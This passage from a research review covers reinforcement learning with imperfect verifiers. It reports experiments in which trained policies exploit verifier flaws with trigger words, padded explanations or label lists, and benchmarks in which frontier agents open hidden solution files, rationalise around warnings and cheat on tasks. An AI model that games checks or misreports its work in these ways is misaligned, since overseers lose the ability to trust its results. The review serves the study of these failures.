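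The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not control whether it moves toward correct answers or accepted errors. Moya and colleagues show that under gradient flow from the original model, the divergence stays below $(1-a_0)/\beta$, where $a_0$ is the initial acceptance. The probability of an accepted error then changes by at most the square root of half the divergence. With $a_0=0.6$, guaranteeing a change of no more than ten percentage points requires a $\beta$ of 20, which would leave little room for learning. With DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.001, the divergence limit is 400 nats, which is too large to guarantee anything about the change in accepted errors.

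With a pass-or-fail verifier, the policy that exactly maximises the average reward minus this penalty behaves better than these limits suggest. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. Correct answers and accepted errors to the same question earn the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and $h$ does not change. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, correctness then rises with acceptance. Training that stops early, or that adjusts many answers through shared parameters, may produce a quite different policy. If a policy has learned to prefer correct answers to accepted errors, which raises $h$, the penalty also pulls it back toward the original mix.

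Verifiers that output an unbounded score can fail much more severely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true quality plus an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score even though they barely diverge from the original model and their answers are no better.

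Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy can raise its average score by at least 10 by producing errors above 10,000 in one answer out of 1,000 and leaving the rest unchanged. This requires a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats from the original policy. Producing errors above a million in one answer out of 100,000 gives at least the same gain with about 0.0003 nats. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, the first shift would require about 10 nats.

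Kwa and colleagues also state that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the optimal policy's quality instead grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The theorem is slightly too broad, because its definition of light tails includes exponential ones. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the error's tail is $e^{-t}$, an optimal policy exists only for penalty weights $\beta$ above 1, and its average quality never exceeds one standard deviation above the original. The result holds for thinner tails, such as those of a normal distribution.

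The paper examined two open reward models to see which case is realistic. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring strings also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string in 1% of answers would take about 13 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it cannot rule out rare ones with extreme scores.

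The theorem seems to imply that overoptimisation should not occur if errors are light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers, and no score threshold picks out the very good ones. A drift penalty doesn't remove this dependence between error and quality.

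A pass-or-fail reward cannot have a heavy tail, so it avoids the catastrophic case. For unbounded scores, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests capping how much more likely any single action can become, instead of penalising the average divergence. If no answer could become more than 100 times as likely, an exploit that the original model writes once in a billion answers would appear at most once in ten million, however high its score. The same limit would apply to a correct solution that the original model finds equally rarely.

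## Which verifier errors do harm in training

Studies of imperfect rewards reach opposite conclusions. In some, models trained with a fifth of the verdicts reversed did almost as well as models trained with exact verdicts. In others, training with a verifier that accepted very few wrong answers at the start reduced accuracy to almost zero. Most of the disagreement arises because the verifiers made different kinds of error, and a policy can learn to cause only some of them.

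### The case that errors only slow training

The theoretical case comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. They model a verifier that accepts each correct answer with probability $t$ and each wrong one with probability $f$, as if it tossed a fresh coin every time. The average reward for a correct answer is then $t$ and for a wrong one $f$, so the gap between them is Youden's index, $J=t-f$. In the simplest version of the model, if $w$ is the share of wrong answers to a question, GRPO changes it at the rate

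$$\dot w=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, $w$ shrinks toward zero however poor the verifier is, and the errors affect only how long this takes. If $J$ is below zero, the policy unlearns what it knew.

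Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python problems while reversing test verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. The table gives the average over five runs after 1,410 steps.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | $J$ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
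| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction was right in every row. But training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have caught up.

In theory, the delay can also be very long. Late in training with an exact verifier, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to $1/\text{time}^2$. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, that share falls only in proportion to $1/\text{time}$. To cut the remaining errors by a factor of 100, training must then run 100 times as long, rather than 10 times. If developers add a penalty for drifting from the original model, $w$ settles at a level that depends on $J$, so noise also changes the final result.

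Of the two verifiers with $J=0.3$, the one that accepted more wrong answers did more harm than the one that rejected more correct ones. The start of training explains this better than the late-training rates with which Rad and colleagues connect it, because those rates favour the verifier that accepts too much. When most answers are wrong, a strict verifier's rewards vary less, and dividing by their standard deviation makes the updates larger. For a question the model gets right 12.8% of the time, with the groups of eight used in the experiment, the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is about 25% larger under the strict verifier.

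In the best-known experiment, reported in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they reversed all the verdicts on its group of answers with a fixed probability. Reversing 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one point compared with exact tests, though given the variation between runs the loss could be as high as 2.9 points. Reversing 30% lowered it by about two points, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially.

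The arithmetic of GRPO explains part of this tolerance. Reversing all the verdicts in a group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is $(1-2q)A$, so reversing 20% of groups reduces it to $0.6A$ without changing its sign. Reversing the verdicts on individual answers scrambles the ranking within a group, and seems to do more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best validation score averaged 0.891 with reversed groups, 0.864 with reversed answers and 0.854 with reversed unit tests, compared with 0.900 with no noise. The two lower figures rest on only two runs each, but they suggest that a claim such as "RLVR tolerates 15% noise" means little without specifying what the noise was applied to.

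Random errors have also done more damage in other experiments. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although $J$ is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower progress. Another study used a fixed amount of training, a drift penalty and none of GRPO's usual clipping, and random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

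Some gains under noise may not come from the reward. Training with completely random rewards, for which $J$ is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, although Llama models gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi report that the Qwen model could complete more than half of the benchmark's problems when given 60% of their text, so its training data probably included many of them. Researchers still dispute whether this prior exposure or a side effect of the training algorithm explains the gain.

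### Errors that depend on the answer

In most of these experiments, the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Egashira and colleagues call such errors *random*. No wording makes a wrong answer more likely to pass, so the policy has nothing to exploit, and $t$ and $f$ stay the same throughout training. An error is *systematic* if it depends on some other property of the question or the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

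Youden's index, measured before training, does not distinguish systematic errors from random ones. The earlier verifier that accepts wrong answers ending with a confident restatement of the question starts with $J=0.9-0.1=0.8$. Once every wrong answer has that ending, $J$ falls to $0.9-1=-0.1$. If the errors had been random at the same initial rates, $J$ would have stayed at 0.8.

Plesner and colleagues state that their artificial noise does not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. Two other runs in their paper hint at the difference. In these runs, they had a language model predict which unit tests each program would pass instead of running the tests. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90%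 of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong programs relative to correct ones. There was only one run per judge, and each judge graded a different policy's programs, so the comparison cannot show exactly what went wrong.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues (May 2026) built systematic errors into a verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and changed one rule of the verifier at a time. The models had to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could compute the exact answer and measure true accuracy at every step. The table gives accuracy on new sums.

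| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
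| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into *delay*, where accuracy lags but ends up about as high as with an exact verifier; *plateau*, where it rises and then stalls at a lower level; and *collapse*, where it falls. They count random errors as delay, but that label fits poorly for OLMo with half its correct answers rejected, because it was still 13.5 points behind when training ended.

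Systematic rejections did surprisingly little harm, even in an extreme case. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so at the start it accepted almost nothing and $J$ was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic. Youden's index can therefore overstate the harm from a verifier's errors as well as understate it, because a policy can learn to avoid triggering an error. The policy cannot do this if the verifier rejects every answer to some kind of question.

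Wrongly accepting answers led to plateaus and collapses. With the 10% tolerance, the verifier accepted almost every answer by about step 50. That left almost no signal, so further training could not help. The outcome with "Certainly" was similar, but the policy kept some of its skill because it mostly still did the sum properly after opening with the word.

With "python", the policy wrote a short Python program instead of just adding the word to a normal solution. It followed the program with an "output" block containing a made-up number, since it couldn't run the code. Every such answer earned the full reward, and the policy lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

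### Conditional advantage

To explain why one word was so much worse than the other, Egashira and colleagues measured how well answers containing a given phrase tend to do. Let $S_\tau$ be the sampled answers that contain the phrase $\tau$, and $A^*(y)$ the advantage that answer $y$ would have if the rewards were exact. The *conditional advantage* is the average

$$C(\tau)=\frac{1}{|S_\tau|}\sum_{y\in S_\tau}A^*(y)$$

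Suppose four answers in a group of eight are correct, so each correct answer has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. $C$ is +0.5 if the phrase occurs in three correct answers and one wrong one, and −0.5 if it occurs in one correct answer and three wrong ones.

They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

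| Phrase | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with good answers led to a plateau, because the policy used them more and more while still solving many of the sums. Phrases associated with bad answers led to collapse if they were common at the start. The last policy in the table repeated its instructions, which contain the words "reason step by step", and never gave an answer. If a phrase associated with bad answers was rare at the start, the policy usually stopped using it and it did no damage.

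Egashira and colleagues explain the rare phrases by saying that the exact reward does not reinforce them. That is incomplete, because the policy was training on the flawed reward, which gave the full score to every answer containing the phrase. A more likely explanation is that these answers competed with correct answers, which earned the same reward. Correct answers were more common than "let me verify" at the start, so training reinforced them more often. This agrees with the three-answer case in Moya and colleagues' growth theory, where the more common of two rewarded answers prevails.

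Some errors are also hard for a policy to reach or not worth exploiting. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so rewarding that word, which ruined the two other models, had no effect on it. Wrongly accepting answers of a certain length only delayed most runs, presumably because a policy can't control length very precisely. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only half the time, the policies did not exploit it. At 80%, the Qwen run began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. This is likely because a correct answer always earns the reward, so learning the arithmetic eventually earns more reward than a trick that sometimes fails.

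### A smaller error region that did more harm

The verifier with the 10% tolerance accepts wrong answers on both sides of the right one. Egashira and colleagues also tested one-sided versions of this kind of verifier, which accept only the wrong answers that are too high, or only those that are too low. A one-sided verifier makes strictly fewer errors on any given set of answers, yet training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo.

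Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's arithmetic is off by up to 5 in either direction. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, the policy gets no extra reward for shifting its answers away from 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, answers centred on 100 fail about half the time, while answers centred on 105 always pass. The one-sided verifier therefore rewards consistent overestimates. Egashira and colleagues suggest this kind of incentive as the cause, though they did not test it separately.

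### Occasional rewards from an oracle

Developers may be able to run an exact check on some training steps. When Egashira and colleagues used the oracle once every ten steps, the plateaus mostly turned into delays. Training with the "python" verifier still collapsed at that rate, but more slowly. Preventing the collapse took an oracle reward on every second step, which would avoid only half of the exact checks.

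In most cases the policy still kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. This makes sense because once nearly every answer contains the trigger, the flawed verifier accepts almost all of them, so training steps that use it teach the policy almost nothing. Steps that use the oracle still reward correct arithmetic.

### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact oracle

The trigger words in the arithmetic task were artificial, whereas *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, from November 2026, uses flaws that resemble the shortcuts developers take when they build a verifier. The task is to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request by an AI agent. Each request is described by ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. A computer can check all 124,416 possible combinations of their values, so it can list every minimal reason for a decision.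 A minimal reason is a set of features whose values settle the decision whatever the other features are, and which would no longer settle it if any feature were dropped.

The oracle scores an explanation by the fraction of cited features that matter (precision) and the fraction of a minimal reason they cover (recall), combined as an F1 score. Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that cites only those three scores 1, while one that also cites five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and scores about 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient to settle the decision gives both explanations full marks.

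Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations of different true quality, with ties counting half. They used prepared explanations of known quality, so they didn't need a policy. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps with each verifier. The model's true score on unseen policies started at 0.731. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two runs.

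| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only: checks "allow" or "block" and ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency: ignores irrelevant extra features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only: checks coverage of a minimal reason | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy: misreads each feature with probability 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
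| Coarse: treats similar features as one | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale: lacks one rule of the security policy | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge: reads off the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

(The judge's selection error comes from a separate measurement on the kind of policies used in training.)

The runs fell into four patterns:

- *Hacking.* With the sufficiency verifier, the policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In one run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall-only verifier led to the same behaviour.
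- *Starvation.* The outcome-only verifier gave no signal in 137 of 150 steps, because nearly every answer already had the right decision and earned the same reward.
- *Dilution.* The noisy verifier blurred the signal without giving the policy a trick to learn.
- *No clear harm.* The coarse and stale verifiers and the language-model judge gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO learns mainly from rankings.

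The judge is a useful case because its training-time scores started well above the true ones (0.884 compared with 0.731), and the researchers had informally expected hacking. Its low selection error was a better predictor than its inflated scores. But the judge had only one run, and the two exact runs differ by 0.067, so a small effect would go undetected.

The noisy runs ended below their starting score, which seems to contradict the claim that random errors only slow training. One reason is that misreading 15% of features affects about 80% of explanations, since there are ten features. The noise is also systematic by Egashira and colleagues' definition, because the size of the error depends on the answer. If one set of three features settles the decision, misreading lowers the score of an explanation that cites exactly those three by about 0.2 points on average, but barely changes the score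 of one that cites all ten.

### Selection error as a predictor

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* summarises the runs with a simple formula for the damage, meaning how far the true score ends below that of the exact verifier:

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error, again measured on the training policies, and $u$ is the share of steps that give any signal. Including $u$ matters because a verifier that ranks badly but accepts everything can't change the policy. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. With $s=0.2$ and $u=0.6$, the predicted damage is 0.22 for a verifier that overrates explanations and 0.09 for one that underrates them.

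The researchers fitted this formula to 13 runs after seeing the results, then repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several settings. Some of the results were replicated. The sufficiency verifier did harm in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, and the policy padded its explanations every time. As before, verifiers that overrate explanations did more harm than others with the same selection error.

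The size of the damage did not replicate. Damage from the sufficiency verifier was 0.218 in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the repeats, and the slopes fell to about 0.57 and 0.18. Changing the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision or the length of training did not explain the gap. A weak policy from the Phi family showed almost no damage at first, but the damage rose to 0.087 after more preparatory training on examples. A policy may therefore need some competence before it can exploit the flaw.

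The starvation pattern was less stable than it first appeared. In one repeat, the outcome-only run lost 0.094, as much as the sufficiency run, although its verifier's score stayed near its maximum. A policy that receives almost no signal can evidently still drift. One of the coarse verifier's original runs also did worse than predicted. Selection error is therefore a good warning sign, but developers cannot use it to predict how much quality a policy will lose when trained against a given verifier.

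### Naturally weak unit tests

Researchers introduced the flaws in these experiments. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026), Zhang studied flaws that were already in a public test suite. MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems with these tests as the reward, and again with about 105 additional tests per problem from MBPP+. Everything else was the same, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the criterion that a loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable.

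Both sets of models then attempted 292 new problems, scored with the additional tests. Those trained on the strong tests did better by 0.20 points, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the difference. During training, however, the weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward, almost all of which was measurement inflation.

Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that earned reward under the weak tests but failed the additional ones, and found that 47.57% were actually wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed because of problems with the additional tests or their conventions. Earlier rounds of the check put the share of wrong programs at 69% and then 60%, and it fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was an accepted error, so all the positive reinforcement went to code that failed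 the stronger tests.

The small loss is not very reassuring, because the models learned little from training. Their scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by less than two on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the gain.

### Selecting old mistakes or learning new ones

Zhang distinguishes two ways a weak test can reward wrong programs. In *selection*, the test misses mistakes the model already makes. In *learned exploitation*, training makes the model better at producing wrong programs that pass the test. Both inflate the reward, but only learned exploitation should get worse as training continues.

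The evidence favours selection:

- Accepted errors made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise.
- Zhang sampled programs from three untrained models on 11 recurring errors and kept those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. For nine of the errors, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training.
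- On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 of the truly wrong programs were different. A policy that had discovered a trick would probably repeat it.

A check before training could also predict where the errors would occur. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what fraction of the programs that passed the weak tests failed the strong ones. Across problems, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the rate of accepted errors during training. On the problems the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were accepted errors, compared with 2.1% on the others.

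Two more models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, gave similar results, with 45% and 63% of accepted errors truly wrong. Zhang then trained both for 800 steps and again found no growth. This is fairly strong evidence against growth for DeepSeek-Coder. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because the experiment would have missed an increase of about four points more than half the time.

### Why the results differ

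Whether accepted errors spread during training probably depends partly on how many questions a single trick works on. Writing "python" earned the reward for every sum, and padding worked on every explanation, so each success reinforced a habit that earned the reward again on the next question. An MBPP test with a gap accepts a particular wrong program for one problem, and learning that program helps little on others. This is an inference, since none of the studies varied this directly, but it would explain why accepted errors spread in some experiments and not in Zhang's.

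Errors confined to particular questions can still do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The loss grew steadily with the number of errors.

If a trick does work across questions, the policy still has to find it. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that the trick has to be fairly common at the start, or to occur alongside correct answers so that it becomes more common as they do. A larger model could therefore be less or more likely to learn the trick, because it starts with more correct answers, which compete with the trick, but can also produce a wider range of behaviour. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model,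 the "python" verifier still caused a collapse, so size alone does not protect against a trick the model can find. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might still find general weaknesses in the same tests.

More training probably helps when the verifier's errors are random, but not when the policy can exploit them. With random errors, the reward still favours correct answers, so the policy can catch up. With exploitable errors, the verifier ends up accepting almost everything, and accuracy stalls or has already collapsed. A short experiment can be misleading in both cases, because a delay in learning may look like a permanent loss, or the experiment may end before the policy has learned to exploit the errors.

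Gupta and Joshi reach much the same conclusion from their survey, that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. But 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

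## Exploited verifiers in large language models

Most of the policies in the previous section's experiments were small, and the researchers had usually planted the verifier's flaw. Larger models also exploit verifiers with unintended flaws.

### Lists in place of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues tested 14 language models on 1,000 logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (April 2026). Each puzzle describes trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short rule that picks out the eastbound trains.

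In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A model can also answer "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", which repeats the labels and is useless for any other train. Both answers pass the usual check, which applies an answer to the given trains and accepts it if it marks every eastbound train and no westbound train as eastbound.

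Helff and colleagues separate the two by renaming the objects and checking the same answer again. The trains become t1 and t2, and the cars become c1 and c2, while the colours stay the same. The rule still works because t1 has a red car and t2 does not. The list fails because it includes only train0 and train1, which leaves t1 without a label. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The test needs only the model's output, so outsiders can run it on closed models. However, it catches only lists that use names. An answer that described each eastbound train by its unique mix of colours and loads would pass both checks without capturing any general pattern.

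The table shows ten of the results. The last column also counts the shortcuts, which gives the score on the 250 hardest puzzles under the original check alone.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles solved with a rule | Hardest puzzles passing the original check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 30% |
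| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-5 chat | 0 | 14% | 14% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 7% | 7% |

GPT-5 nano would score much higher than GPT-5 on the hardest puzzles under the original check, even though it found a real rule for only 3% of them.

Shortcuts became more common as the puzzles got harder, with 40 in the easier half of the benchmark and 458 in the harder half. They also increased with reasoning effort. Helff and colleagues count 0, 32 and 84 for GPT-5 mini at low, medium and high effort (their table gives 83 for the last). From low to high effort, the model also solved roughly 250 more puzzles with a real rule, about three for every additional shortcut.

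None of the eight models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR took the shortcut. The last three rows of the table are models from this group. The classification of OpenAI's models is presumed. Weakness at the task does not explain the difference, since GPT-4.5 did about as badly as GPT-5 nano on the hardest puzzles but never listed labels. RLVR does not always lead to shortcuts, however. Two OLMo-3 models trained with it took none, while OLMo-3.1, which was trained the same way for longer, took 13.

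A training experiment by Helff and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, using the original check as the reward for one copy and the renamed check for the other. In the run rewarded by the original check, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The score on the original check then kept rising while the score on the renamed check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the run rewarded by the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

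Since only the verifier differed, the flawed check very probably made the shortcut rewarding. Nobody had taught the model the shortcut first, unlike in Moya and colleagues' digit experiment. The result is closer to measurement inflation than to reward hacking in the strict sense, because the score for real rules stalled but did not fall. It also fits the idea that accepted errors spread when one trick works on many questions, since a list of labels passes the flawed check on every puzzle.

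These results all come from one benchmark about trains, and the training result comes from one small model. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens in mathematics or other kinds of reasoning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also links reinforcement learning to exploits, in a comparison on other tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's reasoning model trained only by reinforcement learning, took shortcuts more often than DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model.

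### A judge fooled during training

Developers have also run into this problem while training agents. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which an agent uses simulated phone apps for tasks such as sending messages or booking cabs. The verifier checks every action that changes something against a list of correct actions. Fields such as identifiers must match exactly, while a language model judges free text such as messages. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to write outputs that led this judge to accept wrong actions. The researchers added a further check, and the exploit stopped.

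On 450 hand-labelled runs, the benchmark's verifier had a precision of 0.99, compared with 0.53 for a language model judging alone. As with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, high precision on fixed data may not carry over to training.

### How often current models do it

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that models from several developers were exploiting bugs in its scoring code. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies. Several groups have since tried to measure how often such exploitation happens.

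In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (August 2026) set a trap in each of 89 command-line tasks by putting the reference solution and the hidden tests in a folder named "admin" that the agent could reach. Software recorded every access to those files, so nobody had to judge whether an agent had looked. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed them, under four of the five instructions tested.

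| Model | No instruction | Warned against unintended solutions | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the second column of figures the most realistic, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but can't list loopholes that nobody has found yet. The first column is harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues describe the folder's README file as a notice not to explore, but its printed text only explains what the folder contains, so an agent that reads it without any instruction has not clearly broken a rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the file and offered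 to redo the work without it.

Some agents reasoned their way around the warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro considered whether using the reference solution was an exploit and decided that it was legitimate problem-solving. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents but reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the files. Such reasoning is common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale.

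These rates are lower bounds on all cheating, because the software cannot detect other exploits. They also differ slightly from the rate of accepted errors, because a program copied from the reference solution may be correct. Accepting a correct copy is an error only if the target is that the agent solves the task itself.

Cheating can greatly inflate scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Some models cheated, for example by searching the web for a published answer. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Strict instructions cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more, as Gemini did when Roth and colleagues warned it.

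The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 private scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for older models. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and the Gemini 4 models in between 8.0% and 19.5%.

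Rates therefore seem to be falling from one generation to the next, at least on this test. The estimates are rough, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The Gemini comparison is also uneven, because Flash models are smaller than the developer's best models. Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than fooling a verifier. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using.

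Other tests show no such trend. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks in July. According to a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%.

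How often a model cheats depends on the test. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models they tested, including Claude Opus 5, on two other benchmarks. On one, whose tests contradict the instructions so that an agent can pass only by cheating, each model cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On the other, none cheated on more than 2%. The ranking of models also changes between tests. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted folder most often but cheated least on the contradictory tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which used text games, likewise found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

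Evidence from ordinary use is much weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 217 of which a language model labelled as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they don't show how often reward hacking occurs because the number of sessions that went well is unknown.

### From exploits to other misconduct

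A model that cheats on coding tests may do no harm beyond producing bad code. The larger concern is that training reinforces a general tendency to cheat, which carries over to situations where it does more damage.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in November 2025. They first trained a model on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding environments where those tricks worked, which Anthropic had used to train its real models. A control run used the same environments but discouraged cheating.

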